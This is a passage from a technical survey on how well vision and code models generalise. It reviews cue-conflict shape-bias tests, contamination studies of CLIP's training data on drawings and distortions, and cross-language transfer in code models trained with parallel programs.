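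Burgert and colleagues also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape. The icons alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points between people and ResNet-50.

Many of the images are also hard to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged this in a footnote, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

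The convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested also did poorly. When they could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21% on average. Such low scores don't show up in the shape bias, which is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape and texture answers combined. A network that names the shape in 8% of cases and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

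Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. Each image isolates one cue as far as possible. The score for a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the network's guesses, and texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test. But the shapes and textures come from different categories, which the researchers chose for being recognisable, so a value near one half depends partly on their choice.

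Even a flawless conflict test would measure only cue preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers. Cue reliance is how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary images when one cue is missing. A network that can recognise cats equally well by their fur or their outline relies little on either, because it can use the other, but it might still follow the fur in every conflict. Reliance is the more relevant measure for drawings, where texture is often missing rather than misleading.

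### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

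| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture. The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Without that rule, the 28% becomes 36%, and the order of the cues stays the same. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, and the CLIP model came close to the human figures. However, some modern training methods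 hide or mix parts of images, so those networks may have been trained on images similar to the shuffled ones.

Reliance on texture also varied with the task. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images relied on it more than those trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense given that the classes include fields and residential areas.

The comparison between texture and shape depends on the operations having removed similar amounts of each, and they probably did not. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a bilateral filter at almost the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. They acknowledge that the removal was incomplete and that the operations may have side effects.

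### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) mainly object, in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, that a large fall in accuracy could mean either that the network relies on the suppressed cue or that the operation destroyed most of what distinguishes the classes. Measures of texture and shape in the image cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, moving a photograph five pixels to the side sharply lowers its score for preserved shape, although the object is just as recognisable.

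Their solution, the Semantic Degradation Index, estimates how much harder an operation makes it to separate the categories, without using the networks under test. A fixed formula describes each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales, in 21 regions of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues then use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. These combinations define a space of up to 15 dimensions in which every image is a point z.

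If μₖ is the average position of the nₖ images in category k, and μ the average of all images, then

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

measures how far apart the categories lie, and

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where the inner sum runs over the images in category k, measures how widely the images scatter within their categories. The ratio J = S_B / S_W is large when the categories form tight, distant clusters. Altered images go into the same space, and the index is

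SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original).

For example, if blurring lowers J from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Distorting shape until J also falls to 1 does equal damage by this measure, and the accuracies after each change can then be compared.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the texture in images with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the image. They tested five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, at varying strengths of each. At matched levels of the two, all five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

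Jiang and colleagues also replaced both operations, and that change, rather than the matching, may have reversed the earlier conclusion. Without any matching, at one representative setting of each operation, ResNet-50 kept less of its accuracy under Gaussian blur (64.1%) than under grid distortion (72.3%), as did three of the other four networks. Grid distortion bends outlines but leaves them connected, whereas shuffling cuts them into pieces. Gaussian blur also softens outlines more than a bilateral filter does. In measurements by Burgert and colleagues, it left about 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could therefore come from local shape.

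The index records damage to a set of hand-designed measurements, which may not be the information that a network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues also defined the space with the same 800 images they used to measure the damage, so some of the original separation may be specific to those images. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and they limit their conclusion to the operations, models and images they tested.

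Both studies conclude that ImageNet networks depend heavily on fine local detail, but one describes that detail as texture and the other as local shape. No operation used so far removes texture without also damaging local shape, or the reverse. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that convolutional networks ignore shape.

### Does shape bias predict robustness?

If a preference for texture caused the failures, networks with a higher shape bias should do better under many kinds of shift. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, and shape bias did not predict performance across the tests as a whole.

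Shape bias was somewhat more closely related to accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised images. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between the two in networks that had not been trained to resist deliberate distortions. In networks that had, accuracy was highest at a shape bias of about one half and fell on either side.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with more shape bias usually cope better with changes of style but worse with noise. This fits the moderate correlation for renditions and explains why an average over many tests shows so little correlation.

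Other experiments suggest that stylised training improves robustness for reasons other than shape bias. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) compares training on stylised images with training on edge maps, which show only the outlines in a photograph. Both raised shape bias, but only stylised images consistently made networks more robust to image damage such as blur and noise. Stylisation may simply be data augmentation that exposes the network to more varied surfaces, with the higher shape bias as a by-product.

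A network can also improve on sketches while its shape bias hardly changes. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained ResNet-34s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on photographs while also teaching them to imitate the predictions of another network. That other network had learned either from edge maps or from the output of an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. An ordinary ResNet-34 scored 23.7% on sketches and had a shape bias of 21%. The edge-map version scored 27.9% with a shape bias of 27%. The event-camera version did about as well on sketches, at 28.1%, although its shape bias was much higher, at 38%.

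The network that Kihara and colleagues trained on stylised and ordinary images together did best on sketches, at 30.8%. But when they reused its representations for 19 other image tasks, it did worse than the ordinary network on 12. They suggest that its shape bias is high partly because the stylised training images resemble the cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used different style-transfer algorithms for training and testing, but both algorithms produce repainted photographs, so some of the concern remains.

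### How much of the failure on drawings does texture explain?

The gains from augmentation on ImageNet-R suggest that texture plays some part in the failure on renditions, but those gains are modest. Even the most shape-biased network in Hermann and colleagues' study misclassified almost 70% of sketches.

A network also loses much less accuracy when texture is reduced than when drawings replace photographs. Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs, whereas a ResNet-50 keeps only about 39% of its accuracy on renditions. The comparison is rough, because the smoothing left much of the texture in place and a ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. Still, drawings differ from photographs in more than texture. A cartoonist may give a dog huge eyes, leave out its shading and reduce its paws to a few curved lines.

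Networks that rely on texture would therefore do poorly on line drawings, which have little of it, but so would networks that rely on local shape, because the outlines of parts in drawings differ from those in photographs. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need some drawings that keep accurate local outlines without the texture, and others that keep the texture but simplify the outlines.

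## Do models trained on web-scale images generalise, or have they already seen the test domain?

CLIP models recognise drawings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do, in large part because CLIP's training data contain drawings. When researchers removed renditions from the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The models could still generalise to some extent, and other experiments show that this ability grows when a model trains on several styles of picture.

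Radford and colleagues report that the first CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for one of the smaller CLIP models of 63.4% on ImageNet, 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores about 76% on ImageNet, but only about 36% on ImageNet-R and less than 25% on ImageNet-Sketch.

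### Which part of CLIP's training matters?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in at least five ways that might explain its robustness. It was trained on many more images, the images were of different kinds, it learned from captions, it used text prompts at test time, and its contrastive loss function rewarded matching each image with its own caption. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, using effective robustness as the measure.

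To isolate the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained CLIP models on the photographs with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds of model fell roughly on the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the models were weak, and the best of those trained on the Flickr text alone scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on this dataset had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

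A second experiment used almost 15 million captioned images from YFCC, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the images alone, by giving similar encodings to two altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so most of the benefit did not require a language model.

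None of the other possible causes explained much of CLIP's robustness either. Changing the prompts affected effective robustness no more than mixing the model's answers with random guesses would. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line relating accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, so dataset size alone cannot explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of it.

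Shi and colleagues later found that models trained on YFCC look more robust than ImageNet models partly because ImageNet is the in-distribution test. This weakens the comparison between YFCC and ImageNet models, but not the one between the two YFCC models, which learned from the same collection of images. *CLIMP* (2026) argues that a network's design matters as well. Its CLIP models encode images with Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, and the best one averaged 35.2% on five shifted test sets, two points above the best transformer. The transformer did better on ImageNet-R, so this is weak evidence that design explains success on drawings.

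"The training distribution" is also a broad explanation, because it could mean either that varied photographs taught the model features that happen to work on drawings or that the model trained on drawings.

### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first examined sample contamination, where the training data contains the test images or very similar ones. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while the ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

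Researchers measured the similarity of two images by encoding both with a trained CLIP model and taking the cosine of the angle between the encodings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when the training data contained a near-copy, but 35% when the closest training image had a similarity of 0.38. Unusual drawings may be both hard to recognise and rare on the web, so this does not prove that the near-copies caused the higher accuracy.

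They therefore removed the similar images and trained new models. For each test image t, they found its similarity to the closest image in the ImageNet training set,

s*(t) = max s(t, x), over all ImageNet training images x,

and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than s*(t). After this, LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. The starting point was a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which duplicates had already gone, plus the ImageNet photographs.

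Deleting 8.3 million images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Deleting 5.7 million that closely matched ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. When close matches to six test sets were removed at once, the model still scored 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. An ImageNet-trained network with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Close matches therefore account for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over such a network.

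Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their pruning. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of many other animals and objects stayed in the training data.

### Removing every rendition

In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) addressed domain contamination, which occurs when the training data includes images from the test domain, even if none of them match the test images. They set out to train CLIP on web photographs without any renditions.

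The researchers built classifiers to sort the 200 million images by domain because there were too many to label by hand. An annotator first labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous. The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used the rest to choose between them and test them. They kept one classifier for natural images and another for renditions, both built on CLIP.

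The researchers set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. At that threshold, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. The filtering left two datasets, LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because 14% of the ImageNet-R images they checked by hand were natural or ambiguous.

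The classifiers showed that the 2023 pruning had missed many renditions. Renditions made up at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning against all six test sets, or more than 11 million images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets. The rendition score is an average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five of the six styles in DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes. Those five styles are clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles.

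| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, so the first two rows alone could not show that renditions made the difference. In the last two rows, clear renditions replace natural images while the dataset size and training stay the same. Accuracy on renditions more than doubles and accuracy on photographs hardly changes, so the renditions did make the difference.

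On most rendition test sets, a model trained only on natural images reached around 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample, and this gap was stable across training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that larger datasets would behave differently, but some CLIP models train on two billion images, so applying the result to them is a long extrapolation. They also did not control which objects appear in each set. If people draw dragons more often than they photograph them, deleting drawings removes some objects as well as a style.

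Their strongest conclusion, that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation, is slightly overstated. An accuracy of 17.8% is many times higher than chance with hundreds of classes. The models trained on LAION-Natural also had about as much effective robustness on shifted photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, as models trained on ordinary LAION data. CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs therefore doesn't come from renditions, but it may come from unusual photographs in LAION, which the researchers did not try to remove.

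Training on natural images and renditions together also works well. The more natural images a model trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. A figure caption puts the ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:1 and 3:1, while the main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

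### Can a model learn sketches from other styles?

Because LAION-Natural excludes every kind of rendition at once, it cannot show whether a model needs to train on sketches to recognise them, or whether paintings and clip art would be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on data mixtures that separate these possibilities in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025).

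Every mixture started with the photographs with Flickr text that Fang and colleagues had assembled, plus the photographs in DomainNet. Kempf and colleagues divided the object classes into two groups and always tested on the second group in a single style, such as sketches. They kept the training sets similar in size and varied what the models saw besides photographs. The first four rows of the table show the four mixtures, and the last shows an upper bound.

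| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of the other classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, all classes | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, all classes, and sketches of the other classes | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes added | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, without any of DomainNet's sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, about two fifths of the gap to the upper bound. On clip art, the model trained on the other styles scored 27.4%, against an upper bound of 36.6%. CLIP can therefore transfer some of what it learns from one style to another. Adding some styles helped a great deal, but adding others slightly reduced accuracy.

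Adding sketches of the other classes did not help, and in the mixture with many styles it lowered accuracy by two points. Kempf and colleagues suspected that because every training sketch showed one of these classes, the models learned that sketches always do, which is wrong for every test image. To test this, they replaced these sketches with sketches of ImageNet classes that are not in DomainNet and so were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training images were all photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included other styles.

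The result supports the shortcut explanation, but it doesn't establish whether the new models avoided the shortcut. They may have been just as likely to mistake a new sketch for a familiar one, but the test no longer included the familiar classes as possible answers. Either way, sketches of some objects can help a model recognise sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy held up in the 2023 pruning study, which left millions of renditions in the training data.

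Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiments with ordinary classifiers in place of CLIP. Those also improved with more styles but were consistently less accurate, which they attribute to CLIP's richer captions. This seems to conflict with the finding that captions add no robustness. The two results could both be right if captions matter more when the training data contain several styles, because the same word then links a photograph of a dog to a painting of one. The earlier caption experiment used ImageNet images, nearly all of them photographs.

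### Why doodles were the exception

Training on varied styles did not help with Quickdraw, the part of DomainNet that consists of doodles. A CLIP model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of doodles of those classes but 1.7% of doodles of the rest, so what it learned about doodles did not extend to other classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of the captions named the style, so the model might have learned to encode doodles separately from other pictures. They trained a new model with captions that never mentioned style. Its final encodings of doodles were closer to those of other pictures, but its accuracy on the unseen classes fell further, to 0.7%.

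They then looked earlier in the network. For each class in each style, they identified a circuit, their term for the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and the strongest connections between them. The doodle circuit for a class such as dogs had less in common with that class's circuits in other styles than those circuits had with one another. Circuit similarity averaged 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. The internal activations for doodles were also less similar to those for other styles. On this account, the network processes doodles by a partly separate route, which handled only some of the classes in training.

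Styles that did transfer showed the opposite pattern. Kempf and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an encoding into simpler features, and found that training on more styles increased the overlap between a class's most important features in different styles. The overlap rose by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches. These are correlations, and the difference in circuit similarity is modest. The researchers did not test whether making a network share its circuits would improve accuracy on new doodles. Their training sets, at roughly half a million to 10 million images, were also much smaller than LAION.

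### Distortions that are rare on the web

The doubt about drawings also applies to damaged photographs. ImageNet-C tests networks on blur, noise and compression, but the web is full of pictures with these flaws. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that a model is unlikely to have seen before. They applied each one at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and tested 58 models.

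They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on a category, with a bonus for high accuracy. The table compares their accuracy with that of two models, in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-giant was trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and had the highest overall score. ViT-Huge is a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column shows ViT-Huge's accuracy after further fine-tuning on 336,000 photographs with these same distortions.

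| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-giant | ViT-Huge | ViT-Huge, fine-tuned on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs with matching colours | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Short vertical line segments | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Digital glitches with displaced strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
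| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers cut from other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The last column shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them. It is not a measure of generalisation, because the model had by then trained on the distortions. (A breakdown by intensity in the paper's appendix implies quite different starting accuracies for shapes and stickers, about 12% and 45%, but the paper's main results for all models agree with the figures above.)

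Across all six distortions, EVA-giant averaged 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. People did slightly better than the best models on mosaics and glitches, and better than every model on the most intense version of the vertical lines. The best models did far better than people on the other three distortions.

Models and people also failed on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

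κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.4. Between models and people, κ reached at most about 0.45, much the same as in earlier studies of older models.

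Part of the models' advantage may come from the background. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still identify it. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the visible background, which would be a shortcut that happens to work here.

We also can't be sure that the distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues point out that the distortions are harder for models than those in ImageNet-C, and that the distorted images' features are further from LAION's (about 70 on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). Neither fact rules out similar pictures among the billions used for training. Models like EVA-giant were also trained on images with missing patches, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain why they do well on images with stickers and shapes.

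### How both results can hold

LAION-C seems at first to contradict the LAION-Natural study. The best models classify LAION-C's strange images more accurately than people do, but in the LAION-Natural study, removing drawings from CLIP's training data cuts the model's accuracy by more than half.

LAION-C hides or scrambles parts of photographs. At moderate intensities, many patches of real fur, metal or sky survive, so a model that combines scattered evidence well can succeed with features learned from photographs. A line drawing has no such patches, and it may also change the object's proportions. To recognise the drawing, a model needs features that apply to both photographs and drawings, and the experiments with LAION-Natural suggest that models learn few such features from photographs alone.

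EVA-giant is also much larger than the ViT-B/32 networks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained. A ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 36.4% on LAION-C, well below the average person. Neither study took a large model trained only on photographs and tested it on drawings, so it is unknown how much of the loss on renditions a larger network would avoid.

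### Other models and newer tests

More web data does not guarantee robustness to damaged images. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) present DeepBench in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. The program asks the language model GPT-4o which kinds of image damage are realistic for a given use. They applied it to driving, medical images, factory inspection, faces, satellite pictures and photographs of food. CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs, had the lowest average error under damage in all six areas. ALIGN, trained on over a billion pairs, was more accurate than CLIP on clean images of faces (65% against 60%), but its accuracy fell almost to chance under mild noise, while CLIP's stayed fairly stable.

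DeepBench does not show why, because Koddenbrock and colleagues did not check what the models had been trained on. ALIGN may have been trained on fewer noisy pictures, or its design may handle them worse. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models except on natural shifts, such as sketches and renditions. One would expect this pattern if CLIP's advantage comes largely from training on similar images.

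Older test sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists both as out-of-distribution tests. They are out of distribution relative to ImageNet, but not relative to the data that CLIP models usually learn from.

The same problem is harder to resolve for multimodal chat models, because the developers of the leading ones do not publish their training data. On LAION-C, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both between the average person's score and the best person's. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do. Newer benchmarks such as *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) can measure how accurate current models are on altered images, but unless the training data are known, the results cannot show whether a model generalised or had already seen similar images. Even LAION-C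 has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on its pictures.

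## Does training a code model on one programming language help it in others?

Training a model on one programming language often helps it judge, label or add a line to programs in other languages. It helps much less reliably when the model has to write whole programs. In one experiment, reinforcement learning in one language brought little or no improvement in three others. Transfer improved when the researchers first trained the model on equivalent programs in several languages.

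### What two languages share

The function below counts how often each word occurs in a text, first in Python and then in Go.

```python
def count_words(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return counts
```

```go
func countWords(text string) map[string]int {
    counts := map[string]int{}
    for _, word := range strings.Fields(text) {
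        counts[word]++
    }
    return counts
}
```

A word-counting program in Python and one in Go both split the text into words, go through them one at a time, and keep a running count of each word in a table. A model that learned this method and the idea of a loop from Python could reuse both in Go.

The rest is specific to Go. The programmer must write out the types of the input and output and import the library that contains the function for splitting text. Go treats a missing entry in the table as zero, so `counts[word]++` works the first time a word appears. In Python, the similar line `counts[word] += 1` would stop the program with an error. The underscore in the Go loop discards each word's position, because a Go program with an unused local variable does not compile.

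A language model's pretraining data usually includes some code in the target language, so the model does not have to learn that language's details from the source language. Most experiments therefore test whether an improvement in one language carries over to another. This is an easier test than giving drawings to an ImageNet network, whose training data may have included hardly any.

### Reinforcement learning in one language

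Wu and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Each time, they trained it by reinforcement learning on 6,617 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with all answers in one language. They then tested it on 377 other problems, to be answered in Go, PHP or Ruby. For each of these target languages, they compared training in that language with training in each of ten others: the other two targets, Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua.

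Training in the target language steadily raised pass@1, while training in another language raised it only slightly on average and sometimes lowered it. The problems were of the same kind throughout, so a model trained in another language had practised everything the test required except writing the answer in the target language.

The instruct model had also been through preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, and this might have interfered with transfer. To check, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their own models from the original pretrained Llama and repeated the experiment. Training in a different language again had limited benefit. They chose Llama over the Qwen models, which score higher on code, because earlier work suggested that Qwen had probably been trained on benchmark problems.

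### Fine-tuning on equivalent programs

The proposed remedy, Parallel-SFT, changes the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before reinforcement learning. The model trains on "parallel programs", which do the same thing in different languages. To create them, Wu and colleagues used Llama-4-Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, to translate Python solutions to existing problems. They kept only the translations that passed the problems' tests, about 57% of the total.

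They then compared three sets of fine-tuning data. Each had 142,000 coding examples covering the same 3,111 problems, mixed with the same general instruction data. In the first set, every program was in the source language. The second, the parallel set, had solutions to every problem in each of eight languages (Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua). The third, a non-parallel control, divided the examples equally among the same eight languages, but each problem appeared in only one of them. If the parallel set gives better results than this control, the reason cannot simply be that training included more languages.

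After fine-tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning in either C++ or Python. When they trained in C++, fine-tuning on the non-parallel set gave better transfer to Go, PHP and Ruby than fine-tuning on the single-language set, although neither set included those three languages. The parallel set, which didn't include them either, gave the best transfer throughout training. When the models trained in Python and were tested on the other seven fine-tuning languages, the parallel model beat models fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning in the target language itself. Wu and colleagues suspect that models learn more effectively in a language they know well, but they did not test this.

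Using the parallel set did not measurably reduce performance in the source language, Python. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, pass@1 in Python was 12.36% with the parallel set and 12.47% with the non-parallel one, a difference well within the margin of error.

The control doesn't show why the parallel programs help. They may show the model which programs are equivalent, or they may remove accidental links between languages and kinds of problem, which arise when each problem appears in only one language. CLIP models seem to have learned a similar link when all their training sketches came from certain classes, and it hurt them on sketches of other classes.

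Transfer has little practical value for writing programs, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the problems are stated in English and the tests only check inputs and outputs. A developer who wants better Go programs can therefore run the reinforcement learning in Go. For this reason, they added a second task, code validation, in which the model reads a problem and a program and decides whether the program is correct. The training data for this task consist of programs that people submitted, and some languages have few of them. The evaluation data included 75,194 Java programs but only 992 in PHP. The results followed much the same pattern as those for writing programs, with the parallel set giving the best transfer.

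### What changed inside the model

Wu and colleagues also examined whether the models encoded equivalent programs more similarly. They took 312 programs from problems that the models had not seen in fine-tuning, each translated into Go, PHP and Ruby, and recorded the average activations for each program at every layer. If gᵢ is the representation of program i in Go and pᵢ its representation in PHP, the adjusted similarity is

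cos(gᵢ, pᵢ) − average of cos(gᵢ, pⱼ) over other programs j.

The subtraction is needed because a model might represent all programs similarly, whatever they do. A second measure was how often a program's closest match in the other language was its own translation.

On both measures, the model's representations of equivalent programs were more similar after non-parallel fine-tuning than after fine-tuning in one language, and most similar after parallel fine-tuning. Similarity was highest in the middle layers. The first and last layers are probably more specialised because they have to process the text of a particular language.

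This is consistent with the idea that shared representations help a model apply what it learns in one language to another, but the evidence is a correlation across a few models. The translations may also resemble one another in ways other than their function. Llama-4-Maverick was prompted to follow the style of the Python original closely when translating, including its amount of commenting. Translated programs also often keep the same variable names, so a model could match some pairs by those names.

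### Why natural parallel text is scarce in code

Language models transfer skills between human languages much more easily. A model fine-tuned for a task in one language often does well at the same task in another if its pretraining data included both. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this success to translations that occur naturally in the training text. They cite an analysis that found over 30 million translated sentence pairs in the pretraining data of PaLM, a Google language model. People also write about the same subjects in different languages, so a model gets indirect evidence of which words correspond.

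A code file is nearly always written in a single programming language. Different languages also tend to serve different purposes, so a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby. The vocabularies match poorly too. Languages without classes have no keywords for them, and some languages require a variable's type to be stated, while others let it be left out.

Contest programs are a partial exception. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, 2023) describes CodeNet, a collection of about 14 million programs in 55 languages submitted to contest websites. Collections like this contain many solutions to the same problems. But they cover a narrow kind of programming, and a model trained on the solutions as separate files may get no signal that they are equivalent.

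### Where more of the learning carries over

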